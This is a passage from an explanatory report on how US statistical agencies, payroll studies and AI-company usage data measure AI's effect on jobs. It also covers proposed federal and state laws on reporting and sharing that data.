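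Managers' answers can also miss some of AI's effects, and a bigger sample would not fix this. Managers know when they have replaced staff with software, but they may not think of a junior post they never advertised as an effect of AI. A translation agency that shrinks because its clients now use chatbots could truthfully answer that its own use of AI changed nothing. UK firms that expected AI to reduce their employment said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which is the kind of change managers are most likely to overlook.

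### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics can see

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official monthly employment figures, but its regular surveys do not ask workers or employers about AI use. The Current Population Survey, its monthly survey of about 60,000 homes, records people's age, occupation and employment, which allows only rough comparisons between groups such as young programmers and young nurses. If a month's interviews reached 600 employed people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, chance alone could move the estimated size of that group by up to 8 percent in either direction. A real decline of 4 percent in a year would therefore be very hard to detect. Pooling several months reduces this error less than surveying new homes each month would, because interviewers return to the same homes for four months in a row.

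The Bureau's occupational statistics come from a much larger survey of employers and give employment and pay for about 830 occupations. They are published once a year and combine three years of responses, so a sudden change appears late and looks smaller than it was. They also don't include workers' ages, so a fall in junior hiring could go unnoticed if an occupation's total employment stayed stable.

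In August 2026 the BLS published AI exposure categories for 831 occupations, from low to very high. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, its staff used five existing exposure scores, three based on what AI could theoretically do and two based on logs from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. They ranked occupations by each score, then took the median of the three theoretical rankings and the average of the two usage rankings. An algorithm grouped occupations for which this pair of results was similar. The official categories therefore depend partly on company data. Bick and colleagues found that the task shares in these data agree poorly with each other and with what workers report.

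The BLS says these categories do not predict job losses, pay or adoption, and do not separate automation from augmentation. It also says the theoretical scores are based on AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top category. They include customer service representatives, whose employment the BLS expects to fall 5 percent by 2035, and web developers, whose employment it expects to grow nearly 4 percent.

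Those projections cannot serve as evidence of AI's effect either. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technology will progress much as it has before and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing. This rule is sensible for careers advice in ordinary times, but it means the projections will lag if AI changes work faster than earlier technologies did.

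Some government records are available sooner. California matches unemployment insurance claims to AI exposure scores and publishes the results monthly (California Policy Lab, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, 2026). There was no statewide surge in layoffs among highly exposed workers up to May 2026, according to UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026). But graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the tracker would miss most of a slump in entry-level hiring.

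### AI in GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US gross domestic product, has no line for AI in the national accounts. If a law firm drafts contracts in half the time with a free chatbot, the accounts record no purchase of AI. Any gain in output ends up in total factor productivity, the part of growth that measured labour, capital and other inputs do not explain. Errors in measuring prices and quality end up there too.

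Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for indirect evidence of AI's effects. They used Census surveys to identify the industries that use AI most, such as information and professional services, and tested whether growth in those industries changed relative to other industries after 2021. In their main model, AI use was associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs and a shift towards younger, less educated workers. The results weakened when they changed the assumed date at which AI became widespread, though this second model suggested that AI saves labour. Both models provide weak evidence because they have only two years of data after 2021 and group industries into broad sectors.

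The national accounts may take years to capture AI's effects. Highfill and Samuels recall that Robert Solow remarked on the missing productivity gains from computers in 1987, and that economists took about 13 more years to agree that information technology had contributed heavily to growth. During those years, the BEA began counting software as investment, and the BLS improved its price measures for computers. For now, GDP figures can neither confirm nor rule out a modest effect of AI on output.

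### The ADP payroll study

Payroll records cover enough people to track small groups of workers, and they are available within weeks. ADP handles pay for one in six US workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data to September 2025 reports a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The study compares these workers with people of the same age in less exposed occupations at the same firm in the same month. If a firm stops all hiring because interest rates have risen, the freeze affects both groups and cancels out of the comparison.

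*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) ranks occupations by AI exposure score and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

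The 16 and 19 percent figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that the gap has widened. On the newer measure, though, the gap did widen, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent less than a year later. The within-firm estimate has become less secure. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that after improvements to their data, the estimate still points the same way but depends more on how they specify the model.

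The newer measure also exaggerates job losses if people move between the groups. If a graduate who would have become a customer service agent takes a warehouse job instead, exposed employment is one lower than it would have been and less exposed employment is one higher, so the gap grows even though the graduate has a job. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9 percent over the period.

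The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs came mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed occupations. This could partly reconcile the study with the Census supplement, since managers easily overlook people they never hired, but a gap remains. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 19 percent shortfall in that group equals at most a little over 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, while US executives put AI's total effect at 0.09 percent. Either the executives miss most of the lost junior hiring, or AI accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

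#### Automation and augmentation

To look for a mechanism, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index. For each occupation, they related the change in employment to overall Claude use and to the shares of related Claude conversations that the index labels automation and augmentation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percent lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was under 4 percent for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older groups. Augmentation had no significant link to young people's employment and a small positive link to employment among workers over 40. Newer releases of the index gave similar results.

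No statistical agency could have produced this comparison from its own data, because none of them records how people use AI. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of Anthropic's labels. Since those labels ignore the user's job, the automation score for accountants partly reflects students and shopkeepers asking about accounts. Linking each firm's AI use to its own hiring would be a much better test, although firms that choose to adopt AI may also differ from other firms in other ways.

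#### Did the slowdown begin before generative AI?

The most serious objection to the study is that exposed occupations were already declining relative to others before ChatGPT. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as office work held up better in the pandemic, and has since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic gain, returning the two groups to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. Exposed jobs then lost another 17 points, which a return to normal does not explain.

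This is good evidence against the claim that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic, but weaker evidence that AI contributed to it. The decline was 13 points in the 29 months before ChatGPT's release, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the next 43 months, or about 0.40 a month. On average, it did not speed up after generative AI arrived. The timing alone gives little reason to think that a different cause took over just as the first ran out, though that is possible.

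Other differences between occupations matter too. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. Its 95 percent ranges are calculated from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' standard errors.

| Occupational difference adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
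| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate of AI's effect. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as lost learning in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better guide. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may replace the textbook knowledge that degrees certify, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell from the data which reading is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

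The official figures are another reason for caution. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, and 13.2 points in the ADP data. The range for the survey estimate includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, and the sample includes only firms present throughout. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

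Studies disagree about how AI has affected jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites work by Tucker that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have started earlier. It also cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure to AI was associated with higher employment in data through 2024. EIG (2025) tested several labour-market outcomes with five exposure measures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues count it among the studies that found no widespread job losses. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had close to zero effect on pay and employment as of 2024.

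The ADP data show a weak entry-level market in occupations exposed to AI, and a milder form of this weakness probably exists in the wider economy. AI could have caused most of it or very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

### Budgets, response rates and political pressure

The official surveys that could check such findings are losing respondents. About 16 percent of businesses answered the first BTOS supplement on AI, and about 10 percent answered the second. The response rate for the Current Population Survey fell from close to 90 percent in the early 2010s to below 70 percent by 2025. Companies that do respond do not always know whether they use AI. Highfill and Samuels report that the share that did not know rose from 6.7 percent for 2018 to 24.6 percent for 2022 in the Census Bureau's annual business survey.

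The BLS is also short of money. In 2024 it planned to drop about 5,000 homes from its household survey, until Congress provided extra funds. In 2025 it stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources. Cuts like these make small groups, such as recent graduates in jobs exposed to AI, even harder to follow.

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a report that lowered earlier estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. He called the figures rigged but offered no evidence. The BLS routinely revises its estimates as late replies from employers come in. Slower replies can lead to larger revisions, which make the agency more vulnerable to such accusations.

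The law gives the BLS commissioner a four-year term but does not stop a president from ending it early. The protection for the agency's figures comes mostly from procedure. Career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are final. The BLS announces release dates long in advance and publishes its methods. Each year it corrects its payroll estimates against the unemployment insurance tax records that states collect from nearly all employers. An invented jobs total would therefore eventually conflict with records that the White House does not control.

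These safeguards work less well for AI. They protect the calculation of a figure but not the choice of question, as the order to rename AI in the Census survey showed. State tax records can show whether a firm's employment fell but not whether AI was the reason, so they can't be used to check the answers of the 2.0 percent of firms that blamed AI.

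## Proposals for voluntary sharing, new survey questions and mandatory reporting

To learn whether AI is causing a firm to shrink, researchers need data on both its employment and its AI use. Since late 2025, AI companies, legislators and think tanks have proposed many plans for better data, but most would supply only one of the two.

### Access on the companies' terms

An AI company can invite outside economists to study its data without any change in the law. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened its Economic Research Exchange, which gives selected researchers privacy-protected use of its tools and datasets. OpenAI picks the projects, judging proposals on rigour, feasibility and clear milestones, but also on how well they fit its priorities for the programme. The researchers work with OpenAI's economics team and go through "review processes", but the announcement does not specify who does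 the reviewing or whether a researcher could publish a result over the company's objection. The closest counterpart is Anthropic's spring pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, which had clearer rules on reviewing and publishing results.

Programmes like these can produce studies that nobody outside the company could carry out alone. But a company that dislikes a question can reject the project before there is any result to suppress. Outsiders have some protection, because rejected applicants can complain in public and OpenAI has published its current cohort, so anyone can check later which projects never reported. Even so, the output will be separate papers on questions OpenAI approved, which is no substitute for a regular statistic.

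### The Workforce Transparency Act

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) would send company data through the government instead. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it on 30 April. AI providers and businesses that buy AI under negotiated contracts could give the Department of Labor totals showing how use is split among tasks such as writing, coding and research, broken down by place, adult age group and time. The BLS would run the system in coordination with the Census Bureau and put the combined figures in a public database. In *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), Warner's office lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the supporters, along with Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of the ADP payroll study.

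The bill's best feature is that it would create common categories. Each AI company now sorts conversations in its own way, which is probably one reason their task shares differ so much. Under the bill, the Secretary of Labor would define the categories after public comment, and a company's first submission would cover the previous two years. The bill would also set up a working group on publishing labour-market data that combine age with occupation. Such data would help economists check the ADP findings even if no AI company took part.

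Several restrictions would make the company data much less useful, though. Submissions could only cover activity at least 91 days old, which would lose much of the logs' advantage in speed. OpenAI's public Signals data ran to September 2026 by early December, but the Department could not have accepted figures for 30 September until 30 December.

The Department also could not attribute any published figure to a particular provider. Suppose two companies of equal size take part, and coding makes up 60 percent of use at one and 20 percent at the other. The combined figure is 40 percent. If the second company withdraws, the figure rises to 60 percent even though nobody has changed how they use AI. The Department could not publish the separate company figures that would explain the increase.

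Companies would have to leave out anything their contracts or privacy policies protect from disclosure. Business customers are the most likely to have such contracts, and their use of AI is already the biggest gap in the public data. Because AI companies help write these terms, they would have considerable control over what the government can receive. The Department could go to court if it believed a company had knowingly misrepresented data, but the bill gives it no power to inspect the underlying logs.

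Taking part would be optional, and no federal agency could hold a refusal against a company. The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, notes in *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* (2026) that the Labor Department already relies on voluntary data, for example in O*NET. That works because one missing employer among thousands hardly matters. But a handful of companies handle most chatbot use, so a single refusal could leave much of that use unmeasured. However, the companies most likely to matter have endorsed the bill and already publish similar data, so they may well take part.

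### Why anonymous totals cannot be linked to hiring

The bill's most important limit is that companies could submit only totals that do not reasonably allow anyone to identify an employer. This rules out record linkage, or matching records for the same firm or person across two datasets.

In a hypothetical city with 100 accounting firms, 50 use AI heavily and, according to payroll records, 50 have stopped hiring trainees. If the heavy users are the firms that stopped, AI is a plausible cause. If the heavy users are the firms still hiring, AI looks harmless or even helpful. The totals for AI use and trainee hiring are the same in both cases, so only a dataset that records both facts for each firm can distinguish them.

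Totals still have some value, because with figures for hundreds of cities an economist could test whether hiring fell more where AI use grew faster. But cities where AI spreads quickly tend to differ in other ways, such as having more graduates. In the ADP data, adjusting for education alone halved the estimated gap.

The restriction would help protect firms' confidentiality. A firm may not want competitors or its own staff to know how much it uses AI, and in a small town the total for hospitals might describe a single hospital. But an agency can know a firm's identity without publishing it. The Census Bureau, for example, knows which business filled in each BTOS form and publishes only totals. The bill would remove employers' identities before the data reached the agency, which gives up much more information than confidentiality requires.

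### More questions in official surveys

The government could link some data without AI companies' help. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged lawmakers to link businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also wanted employers' wage records to include workers' occupations. With both changes, researchers could study whether firms that report using AI hire fewer junior programmers than similar firms that don't. Errors in the survey would still affect the results. If a respondent says the firm doesn't use AI while half the staff use ChatGPT, the firm is counted in the wrong group, and such errors usually make a real difference look smaller.

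The hearing concerned the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced in December 2025 and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, supports. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, let the Labor Department hire AI experts, and set up a research hub there. The department would also monitor how people move between jobs that AI affects. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and asked for standard definitions. Her request deserves more attention than it usually gets, because new wording alone nearly doubled the AI adoption rate the Census Bureau reported.

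A group of economists also called for better official data in an open letter in September 2025. Senator Mark Warner's office says he has urged the Labor Department, the BLS and the Census Bureau to collect and publish more data. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, has proposed asking households three questions about AI every month.

The Current Population Survey is particularly well suited to monthly questions about AI use because it interviews the same people repeatedly. Researchers could see whether people who used AI at work in one month were more likely to be out of work the next. But if 2 percent of 600 young workers in AI-exposed occupations lost their jobs in a month, that would be only 12 people, so a useful comparison of AI users with non-users would need a year or more of data. Researchers would still learn little about graduates who never found a first job,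 since they have no AI use at work to report.

Agencies are already losing survey respondents, and longer questionnaires may drive away more. Three short questions are unlikely to do much harm, but asking every worker about ten tasks, as the RPS does, would be riskier.

### Asking employers what AI did to jobs

Other measures would require employers to report AI's effects. Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) in November 2025. According to The Conference Board, covered employers would report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining substantially due to AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results every quarter. Federal agencies would also have to report.

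New York's legislature approved a state version, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees would report each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many working hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The state would publish totals by sector, region and business size. The bill's sponsors describe these duties in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and name the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters as supporters. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that the sponsors were still pressing Governor Kathy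 Hochul to act in early September. Whether she has since signed or vetoed the bill is unconfirmed.

Both measures rightly cover jobs that employers did not fill, since reduced hiring explains most of the shortfall in the ADP study. An employer can count the people who left and were not replaced, but it cannot count jobs it never created.

States have also added AI to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice. The PREPARE Act would make them disclose when AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the job losses. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) that the Great American AI Act, a broad discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori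 Trahan, would require the same. The firm adds that the draft would block state laws on how companies develop AI for three years, but not state rules on how employers use it.

| Measure | What employers would report | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Bill in both chambers, December 2026 |
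| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (federal) | AI's role in mass layoffs | Senate bill, hearing in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | AI's role in mass layoffs | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Yearly account of jobs and hours lost or gained through AI | Passed in June 2026, unsigned in early September |
| New York layoff notices | Whether layoffs relate to AI | In use since 2025 |
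| SB 951 (California) | AI's role in mass layoffs, relocations and terminations | Signed September 2026, takes effect July 2027 |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In effect since October 2026 |

The Workforce Transparency Act, which would require nothing of employers, was in a Senate committee in mid-2026 with one cosponsor and no House version, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then.

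#### The trouble with stated reasons

An honest employer may be unable to say what share of a layoff AI caused. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks. The number of claims falls by half, and new AI software handles half of those that remain, so the insurer needs only 25 clerks and lets 75 go. If it counts the fall in claims first, it attributes 50 of the lost jobs to that and 25 to AI. If it counts the software first, the figures are reversed. AI's share is therefore either one third or two thirds, and both answers are correct. The Great American AI Act would protect estimates made in good faith, so the insurer could report either.

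Employers also have reasons to shade their answers, and they seem to give different ones in public announcements than on state layoff notices. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. It counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 by the same point in 2025. The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all announced cuts. Yet in the year after New York began asking about AI on its layoff notices, no notice cited it.

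New York has about 6 percent of US jobs, so a proportional share of Challenger's count would be roughly 8,500. Layoff notices cover only larger cuts and the two periods don't match exactly, but a true count of zero seems implausible. A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that the firm is automating rather than that sales are weak, but giving that explanation on a government form brings no benefit and could attract criticism. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

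Challenger's series has other weaknesses as a measure of AI's effect. It doesn't subtract jobs that AI created, and it leaves out people whom firms never hired. The firm's Andy Challenger said AI was "back in a big way in November after three quiet months", but this pattern is much more likely to reflect when companies chose to announce cuts than a three-month pause in AI replacing workers. Even at face value, the 142,393 announced cuts equal only about 0.09 percent of US payroll jobs.

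GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six federal bills, also asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. In the bills' defence, compulsory reports with fixed definitions would be better than press releases, and if the bias in those reports stayed constant, researchers could still see changes over time. California's law could test this, because the state will have to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology. But it would make more sense to require employers to report facts they know. A firm knows each worker's occupation, pay and start date, so Palagashvili's plan to add occupations to wage records looks more promising than asking for a percentage. Economists could then estimate AI's effect by comparing firms, and other economists could check their work.

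### What AI developers would have to disclose

All the mandatory measures above apply to employers. If New York's act became law, OpenAI would presumably have to report jobs that AI displaced in its own offices, but not how other firms' employees use ChatGPT.

Some federal bills would place duties on developers, but those whose contents are known cover different information. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure standards for powerful models. Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026) lists three items: the training data, how the company trained the model and whether it collects data from users. The list does not include what user data show about work.

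Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in Semafor on 24 September that Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford were proposing a newer bill with disclosure rules for certain AI companies, which the FTC would enforce. An earlier letter from the four senators, published by Senator Britt's office, concerned security, user safety and the reports that companies issue about their models. Judging by that letter, the bill probably concerns safety too. No federal bill is yet known to require developers to hand over economic usage data.

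European and British law gives statistical offices more power to obtain company data. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 created a power to require larger businesses to supply data for official statistics. The European Union revised its statistics law in 2024 so that Eurostat and national offices can obtain privately held data when they need it and have no reasonable alternative. Neither law specifically mentions AI usage logs, so an office that wanted them would have to meet the general conditions. It might also have to get them from a company that keeps them in another country.

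### Combining surveys with provider data

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index that would add AI companies' records to official and private surveys. These companies already count the tokens (small units of text) their models process. They would convert these counts into a common unit, add them up by industry and region, and send the totals to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules for counting. The idea came from SeedAI, a policy group that also supports the Workforce Transparency Act.

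The index would measure how heavily an industry uses AI, which a yes-or-no survey question cannot do. It would also be fast, and Brookings compares it to GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's estimate of economic growth, which is updated as new data arrive. A sudden rise in the legal industry's AI use, for example, could prompt officials to look more closely at legal jobs.

But tokens are a poor measure of economic importance. Building an app takes far more text processing than writing an explanation, so the index would give it far more weight, regardless of what each was worth to the employer. A new model that reasons at greater length could push the index up with no change in the work people do. Providers also often don't know which industry a user works in. A nurse using a personal account at the hospital may look the same as one planning a holiday. Brookings responds that the index is a quick proxy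 and that surveys remain essential as a benchmark. That seems fair if officials use the index to decide where to look and not as a measure of jobs at risk.

The index has the same linkage problem as the Workforce Transparency Act because providers would aggregate the data before sharing them. Brookings' longer-term plans are more useful here, since they include using payroll records and datasets that match workers to employers to study how AI adoption relates to jobs and wages within firms.

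In a fuller version, AI companies would send the Census Bureau each business customer's total use, with an identifier such as its tax number. The Bureau would match the totals to its business register and to payroll records, let approved researchers use the matched data under its existing confidentiality rules, and publish only figures that don't identify a firm. It would not need the text of any conversation. The data would still leave out workers' use of personal accounts, so the Bureau would also need to ask workers about it. Congress would probably have to override the contract terms that the Workforce Transparency Act protects, and some customers would object to the government holding a record of their AI use even if nobody outside the Bureau could see it.
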